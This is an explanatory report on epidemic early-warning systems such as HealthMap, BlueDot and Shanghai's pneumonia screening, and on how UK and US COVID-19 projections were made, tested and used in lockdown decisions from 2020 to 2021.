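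BlueDot uses airline ticket data to estimate where a disease may travel. In its simplest form, the calculation multiplies the number of passengers on each route by the share of them who are infected. If one traveller in 10,000 is infected, a route with 30,000 passengers a month should carry about three infected people a month, and a route with 5,000 should carry one every two months. Early in an outbreak nobody knows the infected share, but it doesn't affect how the destinations rank, because a share ten times higher multiplies every route's figure by ten. The ranking assumes that infected people fly to the same places as everyone else.

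Counting alerts is a poor way to measure an epidemic, because most cases never make the news. Ahmed and colleagues checked HealthMap's US alerts for meningococcal disease, a severe bacterial infection, and found that 83% described diagnosed cases and another 11% suspected ones, so the filter was fairly accurate. But HealthMap found only 30, 28 and 22 cases in 2010, 2011 and 2012, while the CDC's surveillance figures for those years were between 475 and 620. News reports can also be late. Wilson, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *Social media*, describe an attempt to forecast Zika in Latin America in which search data and Twitter posts improved the forecasts but HealthMap's reports did not, possibly because they appeared some time after the cases.

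### Guinea, March 2014

AP's *US bots flagged Ebola before outbreak announced* (August 2014) reported that HealthMap had flagged a "mystery hemorrhagic fever" in south-eastern Guinea nine days before the WHO formally announced the epidemic. The nine days are the gap between HealthMap's first item and the WHO's first public notice, but the WHO had known about the outbreak for longer.

WHO's *Origins of the 2014 Ebola epidemic* dates the Guinean health ministry's first alert to 13 March. The WHO's regional office for Africa opened an emergency event the same day for suspected Lassa fever, a viral disease that occurs regularly in the region. Pierre Formenty of the WHO told Infection Control Today (2015) that his team received the first emails on 14 March and a more detailed description on 18 March. Features of the cases made him fear Ebola. The World's *Here’s how researchers in Boston spotted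 the Ebola outbreak* (2016) gives two dates for HealthMap, 14 and 19 March.

| Date | Guinea's health ministry and the WHO | HealthMap |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | The ministry issues an alert; the WHO opens an emergency event | |
| 14 March | A joint field investigation begins; emails to the WHO describe nine cases and eight deaths | First item, on eight deaths |
| 19 March | Health authorities tell the press of at least 23 deaths | Public alert, using a news report of that statement |
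| 23 March | The WHO publishes its notice: 49 cases, 29 deaths, Ebola confirmed | |

Kalev Leetaru is the best-known critic of the HealthMap story. In a *Foreign Policy* article quoted in flyingpenguin's *Why Big Data Missed Early Warning Signs of COVID-19*, he wrote that Guinea's government had announced the outbreak and notified the WHO before HealthMap picked up its first report. Leetaru created GDELT, a rival news-monitoring system, and the full title of GDELT Project's *Early Warning for Epidemic Outbreaks* credits GDELT with the earliest warning. Still, the WHO's dates support his criticism. The news report behind HealthMap's 19 March alert named "health authorities" as its source, so the alert repeated what officials had just told journalists.

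The case for HealthMap depends on whether it detected the Ebola outbreak on 14 March. According to The World, health workers in Guinea had blogged about patients with Ebola-like symptoms, Twitter users had linked to the blogs, and HealthMap picked up the discussion. That would be an independent signal, though one day after the ministry's alert. But Disease Daily, a news site run by HealthMap's own team, reports that an article about eight deaths in the district of Macenta reached HealthMap on 19 March. If that was the first item, HealthMap's lead over the WHO's public notice was four days rather than nine. Either lead could have been useful to a hospital in a neighbouring country, since the WHO published nothing in the meantime.

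A few days mattered less than the weeks that had already passed without an alert. Ebola reached Guinea's capital, Conakry, on 1 February 2014 and spread to several other districts that month. Neither the health ministry nor any program raised an alert until almost six weeks after it reached Conakry. By March 2015 the epidemic had killed more than 10,000 people.

### Wuhan, December 2019

BlueDot warned its clients about unusual pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The alert came at the end of a busy week:

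- *26 December.* Jixian Zhang, a doctor at a Wuhan hospital, notices similar abnormalities in the lung scans of a couple and their son. *Early Surveillance and Public Health Emergency Responses* reports that the hospital told the local disease control centre about four such patients the next day.
- *29 December.* Health departments in Wuhan and Hubei province receive a hospital's report of unexplained pneumonia among workers at a seafood market, according to *Identifying the outbreak signal of COVID-19*.
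- *30 December.* ProMED publishes a report based on a Chinese online source.
- *31 December.* Wuhan's health commission announces 27 cases, and the national government sends experts. HealthMap collects one news item about the outbreak. BlueDot alerts its clients. Taiwan's disease control agency asks the WHO for information and begins inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan.
- *5 January.* The WHO publishes its first outbreak notice, having asked China for details on 1 January.
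- *9 January.* Chinese authorities identify a new coronavirus as the cause.

People detected the outbreak before AI did. A doctor looking at scans spotted it five days before BlueDot, and ProMED's human network reported it one day before. BlueDot's alert came out on the same day as the city's public announcement.

The claim that BlueDot was a week ahead seems to come from comparing its alert with a later event. *Infectious Disease Surveillance in the Era of Big Data and AI* measures the lead from BlueDot's alert to the official acknowledgement that a new coronavirus had emerged, but the alert was about unusual pneumonia, which Wuhan had acknowledged on 31 December. *Artificial intelligence for coordinating vaccine design, antiviral discovery, and real-world monitoring* drops this distinction and puts BlueDot a week ahead of official alerts about the outbreak. *An Analysis of Body Language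 of Patients Using Artificial Intelligence* makes a worse dating error, placing 31 December one day before 9 January, but it also objects that the press exaggerated BlueDot's achievement and undervalued the human scientists.

BlueDot's list of the 20 top destinations for travellers from Wuhan was probably more useful than the alert itself. The list gave other countries a rough order of risk, and the city's announcement included nothing similar. The natural baseline for comparison would have been a list of the busiest routes out of Wuhan, which may well have looked much the same.

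Valentin, Mercier and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases*, compared ProMED and HealthMap with PADI-web, a French system for news about animal diseases, which found three articles on 31 December. They concluded that local experts were crucial because ProMED, the only system of the three that used them, was also the only one to precede the official notice. A one-day lead in one outbreak is weak evidence for this, although the conclusion fits what happened in the Wuhan hospital.

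Valentin and colleagues also analysed how PADI-web's articles referred to the disease. Until 8 January, 58% of the terms were phrases such as "respiratory illness", and 29% were words such as "mysterious" or "unexplained". By late January, 63% were "coronavirus" or close variants of it. A program that searches for known disease names can therefore miss a new disease in the weeks when an alert would be most valuable. PADI-web partly avoided this problem by luck. Of its 275 relevant articles, 125 turned up in searches for particular animal diseases, often because a journalist had compared the new illness with bird flu or African swine fever. Valentin and colleagues suggest adding words like "mysterious" to the searches, which would catch more new diseases but also more irrelevant stories, such as reports of poisoned dogs.

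### What governments did with the alerts

There is no clear case in either outbreak of a government acting because of HealthMap or BlueDot. Guinea's ministry and the WHO were already preparing a field investigation when HealthMap's first item appeared. Taiwan did act on informal online information, but its government says an official found the warning from Wuhan on an internet forum. Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January, more than three weeks after all the alerts.

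The best example of an alert that had an effect is from 2002, when the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, a Canadian system that collects news reports, picked up early signs of SARS more than two months before the WHO published anything. This is said to have prompted the Chinese government to confirm the outbreak. China had not yet been open about the disease, and the network's reports gave the WHO a reason to ask questions. A news alert is probably most valuable when officials are silent or don't know about an outbreak, but in Guinea and Wuhan they knew by the time the programs detected it.

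HealthMap's developers recognised early on that people could use the site without it changing what they did. *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*, from 2009, reports that the site's keenest users appeared to come from bodies such as the WHO and the CDC, but leaves it to a later evaluation to determine whether they had acted on its information. Page visits are easy to count, but showing an effect would require a record of what an agency was planning before the alert arrived and what it did afterwards.

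A school sick-leave system in Xiaoshan, a district of Hangzhou, China, keeps part of such a record. *数智疾控 翻开“十五五”新篇章* (Liu, 2026), a report for *China Youth Daily*, describes how parents of about 260,000 pupils request sick leave through a phone app. If several related illnesses appear in one school, the system alerts the school doctor, the local clinic and the disease control centre. Each step has a named person responsible and a time stamp that nobody can change. The district credits the system with sparing about 6,000 pupils a year from infection, but this is a before-and-after comparison, and infections also vary from year to year for other reasons. An outsider with access to the log could still see who did what after each alert, and how quickly.

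Several alerts about one outbreak also look like stronger evidence than they are. HealthMap takes in ProMED's emails and the WHO's notices, and the WHO's own system takes in ProMED. Three services may therefore alert a minister to the same outbreak on the basis of a single newspaper article. An AI adviser would overestimate the evidence in the same way, but much faster, if it counted alerts without tracing them to their original source.

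### Three hundred false alarms for each real one

Suppose a national agency's software screens 30,000 signals a month, and one of them comes from a real and dangerous outbreak. The software has a *sensitivity* of 95%, which means that it flags 95% of real events, and a *specificity* of 99%, which means that it correctly ignores 99% of harmless signals. Both figures sound excellent. But 1% of the 29,999 harmless signals is 300, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

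$$\frac{1 \times 0.95}{1 \times 0.95 + 29{,}999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.3\%$$

The agency gets about 300 false alarms for each true one because real outbreaks are rare. A more sensitive program would hardly help. Even at 100% sensitivity, the chance that an alert was real would still be 0.3%. If the agency lowered the threshold to raise sensitivity to 99%, and this reduced specificity to 98%, it would catch about one more outbreak every 25 months but would also get about 7,500 more false alarms in that time.

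A second check helps much more. If analysts examine the 300 alarms and are as accurate as the software, they will wrongly pass on only three. The real event has a 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, chance of getting through both stages. South Korea's disease control agency and the WHO both screen in layers like this. The calculation assumes that errors at the two stages are independent. If the analysts only reread the article that triggered a false alarm, they may well make the same mistake as the software, so the second check needs new information, such as a telephone call to the hospital or a laboratory test.

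Most such checks take little work. Liu describes one from August 2026, when a doctor in the Chinese city of Yichang used a phone to report a feverish patient with mosquito bites, who might have had dengue or chikungunya, viral diseases spread by mosquitoes. Staff at the disease control centre called the doctor and looked up the patient's symptoms and travel. A hospital then diagnosed influenza, which closed the case. A health system could handle three hundred checks like this a month, but not three hundred quarantined districts. In this example, a government that imposed restrictions because of an unconfirmed alarm would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

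### 1,700 suspicious cases in Shanghai

China has since switched from searching newspapers for signs of outbreaks to searching hospital records. According to Liu, more than 50,000 medical institutions now run software that reads electronic patient records and prompts doctors to report infectious diseases. In Shanghai, another program searches these records for pneumonia that might have an unknown cause. It uses more than 20 warning signs, including clusters in a household or workplace and travel to an affected area. If several people at one address develop pneumonia, the program can connect their cases even if they went to different hospitals. It then alerts the doctor and the disease control system at the same time.

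Between October 2025 and September 2026, the program screened more than 220,000 cases of infectious pneumonia at over 400 institutions and flagged about 1,700, all of which staff investigated and ruled out.

If none of the 220,000 patients had a dangerous new disease, the program wrongly flagged 0.8% of them. That is a specificity of 99.2%, almost the same as the imagined agency's. A city of more than 20 million people can evidently sustain the resulting workload, which was about five investigations a day. Laboratory results arrived within 24 hours, and the first round of checks took three days on average.

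Liu calls the absence of an outbreak the hoped-for result. It is for the city, but it can't be used to measure the software's sensitivity, because there was nothing to detect. A program that picked 1,700 patients at random would have had the same record. The result does suggest that the program missed nothing that went on to spread, but the year would presumably have been just as quiet with no program at all.

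The 1,700 negatives also limit how common dangerous cases could be among those flagged. When an event has not occurred in $n$ independent trials, its true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so probably fewer than one flagged case in about 570 is dangerous, provided the checks were reliable. But this low rate mostly reflects how rare new diseases are.

The city could measure the program's sensitivity by running it on records from real past outbreaks, such as the bird flu cases of 2013, or by inserting invented patients without telling the program's operators. If the program caught all of 59 such test outbreaks, the city could be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of similar outbreaks. This result may not apply to the next new disease, which may not resemble the previous ones.

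Liu also reports that investigations took seven days on average in the program's 2024 pilot phase, compared with 25 days for a bird flu outbreak in 2013. The 2013 figure comes from a single outbreak, and ruling out a harmless case is presumably much quicker than ending a real outbreak.

Zhang's first patients in Wuhan were a couple and their son, the kind of household cluster that the program looks for, but Zhang noticed them unaided, and the hospital reported them within a day. The longer delay came before that. *Early Surveillance and Public Health Emergency Responses* counts 20 days between the first known case and the hospital's report, and a program that connected patients across hospitals might have shortened that. Nationally, the software has cut the time from diagnosis to report from 5.2 hours to 3.7, but faster reporting would have contributed little in December 2019 because there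 was no diagnosis to report.

### Language models and the 24-hour goal

HealthMap's dictionaries can match the word "Guinea" in an article, but they can't reliably determine whether "23" is the number of deaths, the number of patients or the date. Language models can make that distinction, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has used several together to extract facts such as the disease, country, date and number of cases from the WHO's outbreak notices. *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (2025) describes the resulting database. Combining models limits the damage when one misreads a notice or invents a number, though models trained on similar text may still make the same error.

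The WHO publishes these notices only after an outbreak has come to its attention, so a database of them can't give an earlier warning, but it can make past outbreaks easier to search and compare. A larger study, the Joint Research Centre's *The Digital Health Perspectives* (July 2026), also applied language models to ProMED's reports and to other material in Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), the WHO's system for scanning public sources. The problems it lists include invented facts and the models' slow adaptation to new knowledge. Slow adaptation is a drawback in a tool for finding new diseases. The centre's August summary of the work, *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026), calls the research exploratory and reports that AI could assemble scattered outbreak information faster than manual review. That finding doesn't show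 how many real outbreaks the models would catch or how many false ones they would add.

Health agencies are already expanding their alert systems. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) is preparing a multilingual alert platform called Epi+, which will start in nine countries in 2027. ECDC's *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026) reports that 40 epidemiologists and technical experts were training for it in Rome in November. In October the WHO set a goal of helping every country, by 2030, to detect and understand new health threats within 24 hours of their appearance. Down To Earth's *WHO pandemic hub aims to detect new outbreaks within 24 hours* reports that the WHO's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) system is central to the plan and that more than 125 countries already use it.

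Etien Luc Koua, who manages health emergency intelligence for the WHO in Africa, told ICT&health in *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026) that detection time had fallen from seven days to two. EIOS now scans news, social media and, in some countries, local radio, and health workers use it daily in the current Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. But the detection figure comes from the programme's own manager, and it depends heavily on whether the time is counted from the first patient or from the first rumour, which gives a much shorter time.

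If the 24 hours are counted from the first infection, the goal cannot be met for Ebola. People fall ill 2 to 21 days after catching it, according to ECDC's *Outbreak of Ebola haemorrhagic fever in Guinea, March 2014* (2014). If the 24 hours are counted from the first patient, meeting the goal depends mainly on clinics and laboratories. The man who carried the virus to Conakry in February 2014 died in hospital four days after he arrived. His doctors had no reason to suspect Ebola and took no measures to protect themselves or the other patients, and there was no report of Ebola for a program to find.

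## Epidemic projections and England's lockdown decisions, 2020–2021

By March 2020, British ministers most needed to know how many people COVID-19 would kill, which they couldn't learn from an outbreak alert. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advised the UK government, and academic modellers in one of its subgroups, SPI-M-O, calculated what might happen under different policies. Their scenario projections featured in the decisions to lock England down in March and November 2020, and in the decision against another lockdown in December 2021. Politicians and journalists often mistook the projections for forecasts, and the scientists' and officials' own wording sometimes encouraged this.

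### Report 9 and the figure of 510,000

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London under the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the virus. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Report 9*, adapted a simulation from earlier planning for pandemic influenza. It follows an artificial population person by person:

1. *Population.* The program places people in households using census data and population density, then assigns them to schools and workplaces of realistic size and distance.
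2. *Infection.* An infected person can pass the virus on at home, at school or work, or in the wider community, and each of these accounts for about a third of transmission. The average gap between one infection and the next is 6.5 days.
3. *Illness.* Of those infected, 4.4% go to hospital. Of these, 30% need critical care, where half of them die. Including deaths outside critical care, the virus kills 0.9% of the people it infects.
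4. *Policy.* The team switches on measures that change how often people meet. General social distancing, for example, cuts contacts at work by 25% and contacts in the community by 75%, but raises contacts at home by 25%.

The team adjusted the number of early infections until the simulation reproduced the deaths recorded by 14 March. The most important remaining input was the *basic reproduction number*, $R_0$, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. They set it at 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6.

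A short calculation comes close to the headline figure. In the simplest textbook epidemic, where everybody mixes at random, the share $z$ of the population that eventually catches the virus satisfies

$$z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}$$

With $R_0 = 2.4$, $z$ is about 88%. The simulation gave 81%, presumably because simulated people keep meeting the same relatives and colleagues. Great Britain has about 65 million people, so 81% is roughly 53 million, and a 0.9% fatality rate gives about 475,000 deaths. The projection of 510,000 deaths therefore follows almost entirely from the reproduction number, the fatality rate and the assumption that everyone carries on as normal. The detailed simulation was more useful for comparing policies. The table gives its results for an $R_0$ of 2.4. At the time, Britain could provide at most about 5,000 critical care beds.

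| Policy | Deaths | Peak critical care beds | Time with general distancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 510,000 | 180,000 | None |
| Mitigation: case isolation, household quarantine, distancing for over-70s | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity | None |
| Suppression: case isolation, household quarantine, general distancing | 85,000–98,000 | 9,700–11,000 | 68–87% |
| Suppression: case isolation, general distancing, school and university closure | 12,000–53,000 | 1,200–5,700 | 81–89% |
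| Suppression: all four of these measures | 8,700–39,000 | 1,200–4,900 | 71–78% |

The suppression figures cover two years. Their ranges depend on the number of new critical care cases a week, from 60 to 400, at which the government starts general distancing.

Ferguson and colleagues considered the failure of mitigation perhaps their most significant result. Even the best mitigation policy would have overwhelmed the hospitals, so they called suppression "the only viable strategy at the current time". They had compared policies only by deaths and hospital demand, explicitly leaving out the economic and ethical implications. They also warned that suppression might not succeed in the long term, and that infections would rebound once the measures ended.

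### How much Report 9 influenced the first lockdown

The government advised people to isolate and keep their distance on the day Report 9 came out, and imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. Ministers' advisers had seen related work before the report was published, so it may have been less decisive than the timing suggests. According to a hearing transcript from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson emailed a Downing Street adviser on 10 March with an Imperial paper on when to introduce restrictions, and was extremely keen for the Prime Minister to see it.

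*Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) reports the Inquiry's finding that the UK's governments already knew of a worst-case scenario in which up to 80% of people caught the virus. The newer information was about hospitals. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that earlier plans had assumed half the demand for critical care that they now estimated, and that they had revised the figure only in the last few days, using experience from Italy and the UK.

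Estimates of the current situation were also changing. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* puts the turning point at 13 March, by which time it was clear that the UK had several times more cases than advisers had estimated. The blog julesandjames (2023) points out that SAGE's minutes did not record a corrected doubling time of three days until 23 March, and disputes a claim by Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, that SAGE had recommended lockdown about a week earlier. Report 9 probably strengthened a case for lockdown that was already forming, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the worsening data.

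### Testing parts of Report 9

The figure of 510,000 deaths can't be scored as a forecast, because its conditions never occurred. It assumed no restrictions and no voluntary change in behaviour, a combination that Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely. Far fewer people died in 2020, but that doesn't show the figure was wrong. The lockdown can't be credited with the whole difference either, since many people would have stayed at home without being told to. The original wording, "We would predict approximately 510,000 deaths", was easy to mistake for a forecast when a headline dropped the condition.

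Some of the inputs can be tested. Antibody surveys can show how many people have had the virus, which makes it possible to check the assumed fatality rate. The assumed early growth rate turned out to be too low. The simulation introduced infections at a rate that doubled every five days, whereas SAGE later settled on three days. Over two weeks, infections multiply by about 7 if they double every five days and by about 25 if they double every three.

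The suppression figures allow a rougher test, because Britain did adopt measures at least as strict as the full package. The Inquiry's figures imply about 48,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, more than the simulation gave for all of Great Britain over two years with all four measures and an $R_0$ of 2.4. Report 9 was too optimistic on this point, despite its reputation for exaggeration. The most likely reason is that the virus was spreading faster than the team had assumed, so the lockdown began later in the epidemic than their calculation allowed for.

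*CovidSim Report 9* (Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon) later provided the team's files for reproducing the tables, and it earned a certificate from an independent code-checking scheme. The certificate is evidence that the program produces the published numbers, but it isn't evidence about whether infections double every five days or every three.

### Four thousand deaths a day

On 31 October 2020, Vallance and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, presented slides on television before the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, announced a second lockdown. One chart included a scenario with more than 4,000 deaths a day that winter. The news report *Covid: Regulator criticises data used to justify lockdown* traces this scenario to Public Health England and Cambridge University, which had produced it weeks earlier. Their projection reached 1,000 deaths a day by the end of October, when the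 actual average was about a quarter of that.

Unlike the 510,000 figure, this part of the projection could be tested on the day of the briefing. The presenters could have compared the curve's starting value with the latest death figures and seen that it was four times too high. The lockdown hadn't started, so it could not explain the gap. A curve with that large an error at its start is a poor guide to the peak. Dividing the whole curve by four would have been a crude correction, but it would have lowered the peak to about 1,000.

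The newer projections in the same briefing were much lower, but they also contained an error. City AM's *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown* reports that the Government Office for Science corrected two slides, cutting the upper ends of the ranges for deaths and admissions by a third. The corrected maximum for deaths was 1,010 a day by 8 December, which implies about 1,500 before the correction. These projections were evidently separate from the one that produced the 4,000 figure, and covered a shorter period. A cut of one third could not have reduced 4,000 to 1,000, although the correction is sometimes described that way.

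Deaths in the UK peaked in January 2021 at a weekly average of 1,200 to 1,300 a day. That peak doesn't show what would have happened without further measures, because England locked down twice that winter. The more transmissible Alpha variant also spread, and an October projection could not have included it.

On 5 November, the Office for Statistics Regulation, the regulatory arm of the UK Statistics Authority, criticised the briefing, mainly for secrecy. In *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic*, it complained that the government had published the sources for the slides three days late. Johnson had also referred to a "reasonable worst-case scenario" whose data and assumptions the government had not shared. Such a scenario is meant for operational planning, such as deciding how many beds a hospital should prepare, and is deliberately worse than what planners expect.

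Vallance told MPs of his "regret" if the presentation had alarmed people, according to The Independent's *Sir Patrick Vallance publicly warned over use of ‘reasonable worst-case scenario’*. The health minister Lord Bethell told the House of Lords that the regulator was "100% right" (Hansard, 2020).

### The case for the November lockdown without the chart

The chart was unsound evidence for the lockdown, but the decision did not depend on it alone. Even the corrected slides allowed for a second peak about as high as April's. Deaths were also rising. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre estimated about 2,850 deaths involving COVID-19 in England and Wales in the week to 20 November, or roughly 400 a day. Most of those people must have caught the virus before the lockdown began on 5 November. The daily figure was far below the chart's curve but clearly above the figure for late October,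 even if the two counts used slightly different definitions.

SAGE had wanted stronger action for weeks. *Covid Inquiry* (2025), an East Devon Watch repost of a passage from the Inquiry's findings, describes Johnson repeatedly changing his mind in September and October 2020. SAGE had warned that the measures he introduced, such as a limit of six people at gatherings, were unlikely to be effective. The Inquiry concluded that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the November lockdown.

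According to the Office for Statistics Regulation, hospital capacity was one of the main criteria for the November restrictions, yet England did not routinely publish figures on it. The government had therefore shown the public weak evidence while withholding more relevant evidence. Whether hospital pressure justified closing businesses depends on the harm done by closing them as well as on the epidemic.

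### Omicron and the lockdown that did not happen

By mid-December 2021 Omicron cases were doubling about every two days. England had already adopted "Plan B", which included guidance to work from home. *SAGE 99 Minute*, the minutes of SAGE's meeting on 16 December, put the peak under Plan B at 3,000 or more hospital admissions a day in England. A government briefing from about the next day, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published, gave SPI-M-O's consensus that keeping to Plan B "would mean" a peak of 3,000 to 10,000 admissions and 600 to 6,000 deaths a day.

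The government kept to Plan B. Admissions in England peaked at a little over 2,000 a day and deaths at fewer than 300, both below the projected ranges. England followed the policy that the scenario assumed, so this is a much fairer test than comparing the projection of 510,000 deaths with deaths under lockdown. The modellers' central assumptions about the virus still need separate scrutiny, and the briefing listed several as uncertain, including severity and protection from vaccines.

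It also explained how officials reached their estimate of the admissions already on the way. They took the share of positive tests with a genetic marker of Omicron and applied it to estimated infections on 12 December, which gave 77,856. They assumed growth of 40% a day for four days, then applied the 0.78% of infections that had led to hospital admission during the Delta wave:

$$77{,}856 \times 1.4^4 \times 0.0078 \approx 2{,}300 \text{ admissions a day}$$

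There was no strong evidence yet that Omicron was milder than Delta. The briefing added that lower severity would hardly matter, because if infections were half as likely to lead to hospital admission, admissions would reach the same number two days later, after one more doubling.

That argument works only while infections keep doubling. Officials put new infections at about 300,000 a day by 16 December. At 40% growth a day, more people would have caught Omicron within twelve days than live in England. Growth therefore had to slow very soon, and further doubling would then no longer offset lower severity. Halving the severity would roughly halve admissions at the peak. SAGE had nevertheless judged with "high confidence", in *SAGE 98 minutes*, that changes in transmissibility and immune escape were likely to affect total admissions much more than any change in severity.

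People were also already changing their behaviour. The briefing reported that journeys on the London Underground had fallen by 26% in a week and city-centre footfall by 25%. It still described a quick drop in growth from 40% to 10% a day as unlikely. A later statement from the modellers, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), noted that the expected rise in admissions among older people had not appeared. It also said that the fatality rate in care homes was much lower than in earlier waves because the virus was milder and vaccines were effective.

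### Whether ministers saw only bad cases

On 18 December 2021 Fraser Nelson, then editor of *The Spectator*, asked Graham Medley on Twitter why the published scenarios did not include a much milder Omicron. Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, replied that the group generally modelled what policymakers asked for, and that policymakers were mostly interested in situations that required a decision. Critics took this as an admission that the government had ordered only frightening scenarios to justify a lockdown.

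The documents don't support the strongest version of that charge. The government's briefing included a chart of future admissions with Omicron at 100%, 50% and 10% of Delta's severity, so its readers did see a very mild case. Earlier in the month, SPI-M-O had also said that little immune escape and very high protection from boosters would keep the peak at or below 1,000 to 2,000 admissions a day. On 19 December, the group's chairs reported on further modelling in which two universities varied Omicron's properties and the timing of restrictions (SPI-M-O (2021)).

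But the summary range, the part a busy minister was most likely to remember, left out the mild cases and gave no probabilities. A minister who reads "600 to 6,000 deaths a day" can't tell how likely 600 is, or whether the number could be lower still. The upper figures of 6,000 deaths and 10,000 admissions may also come from different scenarios, since together they would mean three deaths for every five admissions.

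There was a serious argument for emphasising bad cases, because patients enter hospital a week or more after infection and restrictions work best early. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre warned that evidence of a milder outcome would probably arrive only after the chance to prevent a severe one had passed. On 22 December, SPI-M-O (2021) still found severity extremely difficult to estimate precisely, despite early results from South Africa, Scotland and England. This is a reason to prepare for the worst case, but ministers also needed to know how likely it was before they could weigh it against another lockdown.

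The Inquiry did not treat the outcome as proof that the decision was right. It counted more than 30,000 deaths with COVID-19 in the UK between November 2021 and June 2022, and concluded that the consequences would have been "disastrous" if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants or the vaccines had been less effective.

### The Inquiry's findings and the 23,000 deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its Module 2 report on political decisions in November 2025. It described the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". The Inquiry judged that the March 2020 lockdown was right by the time it came but should have started a week earlier, and that even earlier restrictions might have made it shorter or unnecessary.

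The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) found that SAGE had provided high-quality advice under great pressure, but that there were weaknesses in how the government commissioned the advice and how the advisers communicated it. The government had not stated clear objectives. Medley told the Inquiry that the government had also kept key policy information from the modellers in 2020, according to openDemocracy's *Government’s pandemic modellers ‘weren’t given key policy information’*. Modellers without clear objectives or key policy information have to guess which policies to compare.

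Medley also said the links between SPI-M-O and SAGE's behavioural scientists were "non-existent initially". This was a serious gap because both Report 9 and the Omicron scenarios depended heavily on how people would behave without legal restrictions. Hallett found that modellers, clinicians and behavioural experts were again working too separately during the 2022 mpox outbreak.

Under the heading "Flawed scientific advice", the Inquiry's report criticised the advice that ministers received until the middle of March 2020, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*. Scientists had been cautious about a lockdown partly because they did not know how far the virus had already spread.

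The Inquiry's most widely reported finding was itself a scenario projection about the past. The Inquiry stated in its executive summary that modelling had "established" that a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. It took the percentage from Ferguson's evidence and a paper by Knock and colleagues, then converted it into a number of deaths. Ferguson's group, which did the modelling, was also one of the groups whose advice the Inquiry was examining.

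In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* objected that the word "established" overstated the certainty of the result, which depended on assumptions as well as data. It also objected that the summary described the wrong scenario. Ferguson confirmed that the model had moved both the mandatory lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 figure therefore reflects both changes, and moving only the lockdown would presumably have saved fewer lives.

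In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive and pointed out that the full report says an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented the deaths. Connah also acknowledged that the paper had not made the treatment of the voluntary measures clear, but argued that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model. That argument is reasonable for the direction of the effect. When infections double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by about five, so almost any model will find that earlier action would have reduced deaths in the first wave. The exact number of deaths prevented is much less certain, because people were already changing their behaviour before 23 March.

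Other critics objected to more than the wording. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson's view that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact. UnHerd (2025) accused the Inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on how lockdowns affected mortality. A scientist who gave evidence wrote in allAfrica that the Inquiry was justified in reporting the majority view that the lockdown came a week late, but that surprisingly little had been heard about how Britain could have managed without one.

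The estimate also stops on 1 July 2020. Report 9 had found that, without a vaccine, more successful suppression of a first wave leads to a larger later epidemic, because fewer people have acquired immunity. Some of the 23,000 might therefore have escaped the virus in the spring and died of it the following winter, before a vaccine reached them.

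## Forecasting COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States

American research teams published forecasts for specific weeks, with ranges, for years, so we can count how often they were wrong. The British projections could rarely be checked this way because they described what would happen under particular policies. The American teams forecast deaths fairly well and cases badly. Both the death and case forecasts tended to fail when the epidemic changed speed or direction.

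### The IHME model in New York, spring 2020

The best-known American model of spring 2020 came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, which began publishing forecasts of deaths and hospital demand in late March. Speakers at White House press conferences cited the model, and Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020) describe it in *A Case Study in Model Failure?* as very influential in early federal decisions about intensive care beds.

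Unlike Imperial College's simulation, the first IHME model did not represent infections at all. It fitted a curve to deaths. The team assumed that daily deaths in each state would rise and fall in a bell shape:

$$d(t) = d_{\text{peak}} \times e^{-(t - t_{\text{peak}})^2 / (2s^2)}$$

Here $d_{\text{peak}}$ is the number of deaths on the worst day, $t_{\text{peak}}$ is its date and $s$ sets the width of the wave. A state in the first weeks of its epidemic has too few deaths to determine these three numbers. The team therefore used data from places where deaths had already peaked, at first mainly Wuhan, and adjusted for when each state introduced social distancing.

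The method was quick and needed little data, but the bell shape was a strong assumption. If deaths peak at 800 a day and $s$ is 10 days, the curve gives 485 deaths a day ten days after the peak, 108 after twenty days and 9 after thirty. The predicted decline mirrors the rise and gets steeper in percentage terms, however people behave. In late April the model predicted that New York State would need no intensive care beds for COVID-19 by the middle of May, and its forecasts of bed use stayed too low into early June. Its earlier forecasts, made from 25 to 31 March for bed use on 1 April, had been much too high, and even intervals 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide did not contain the actual number.

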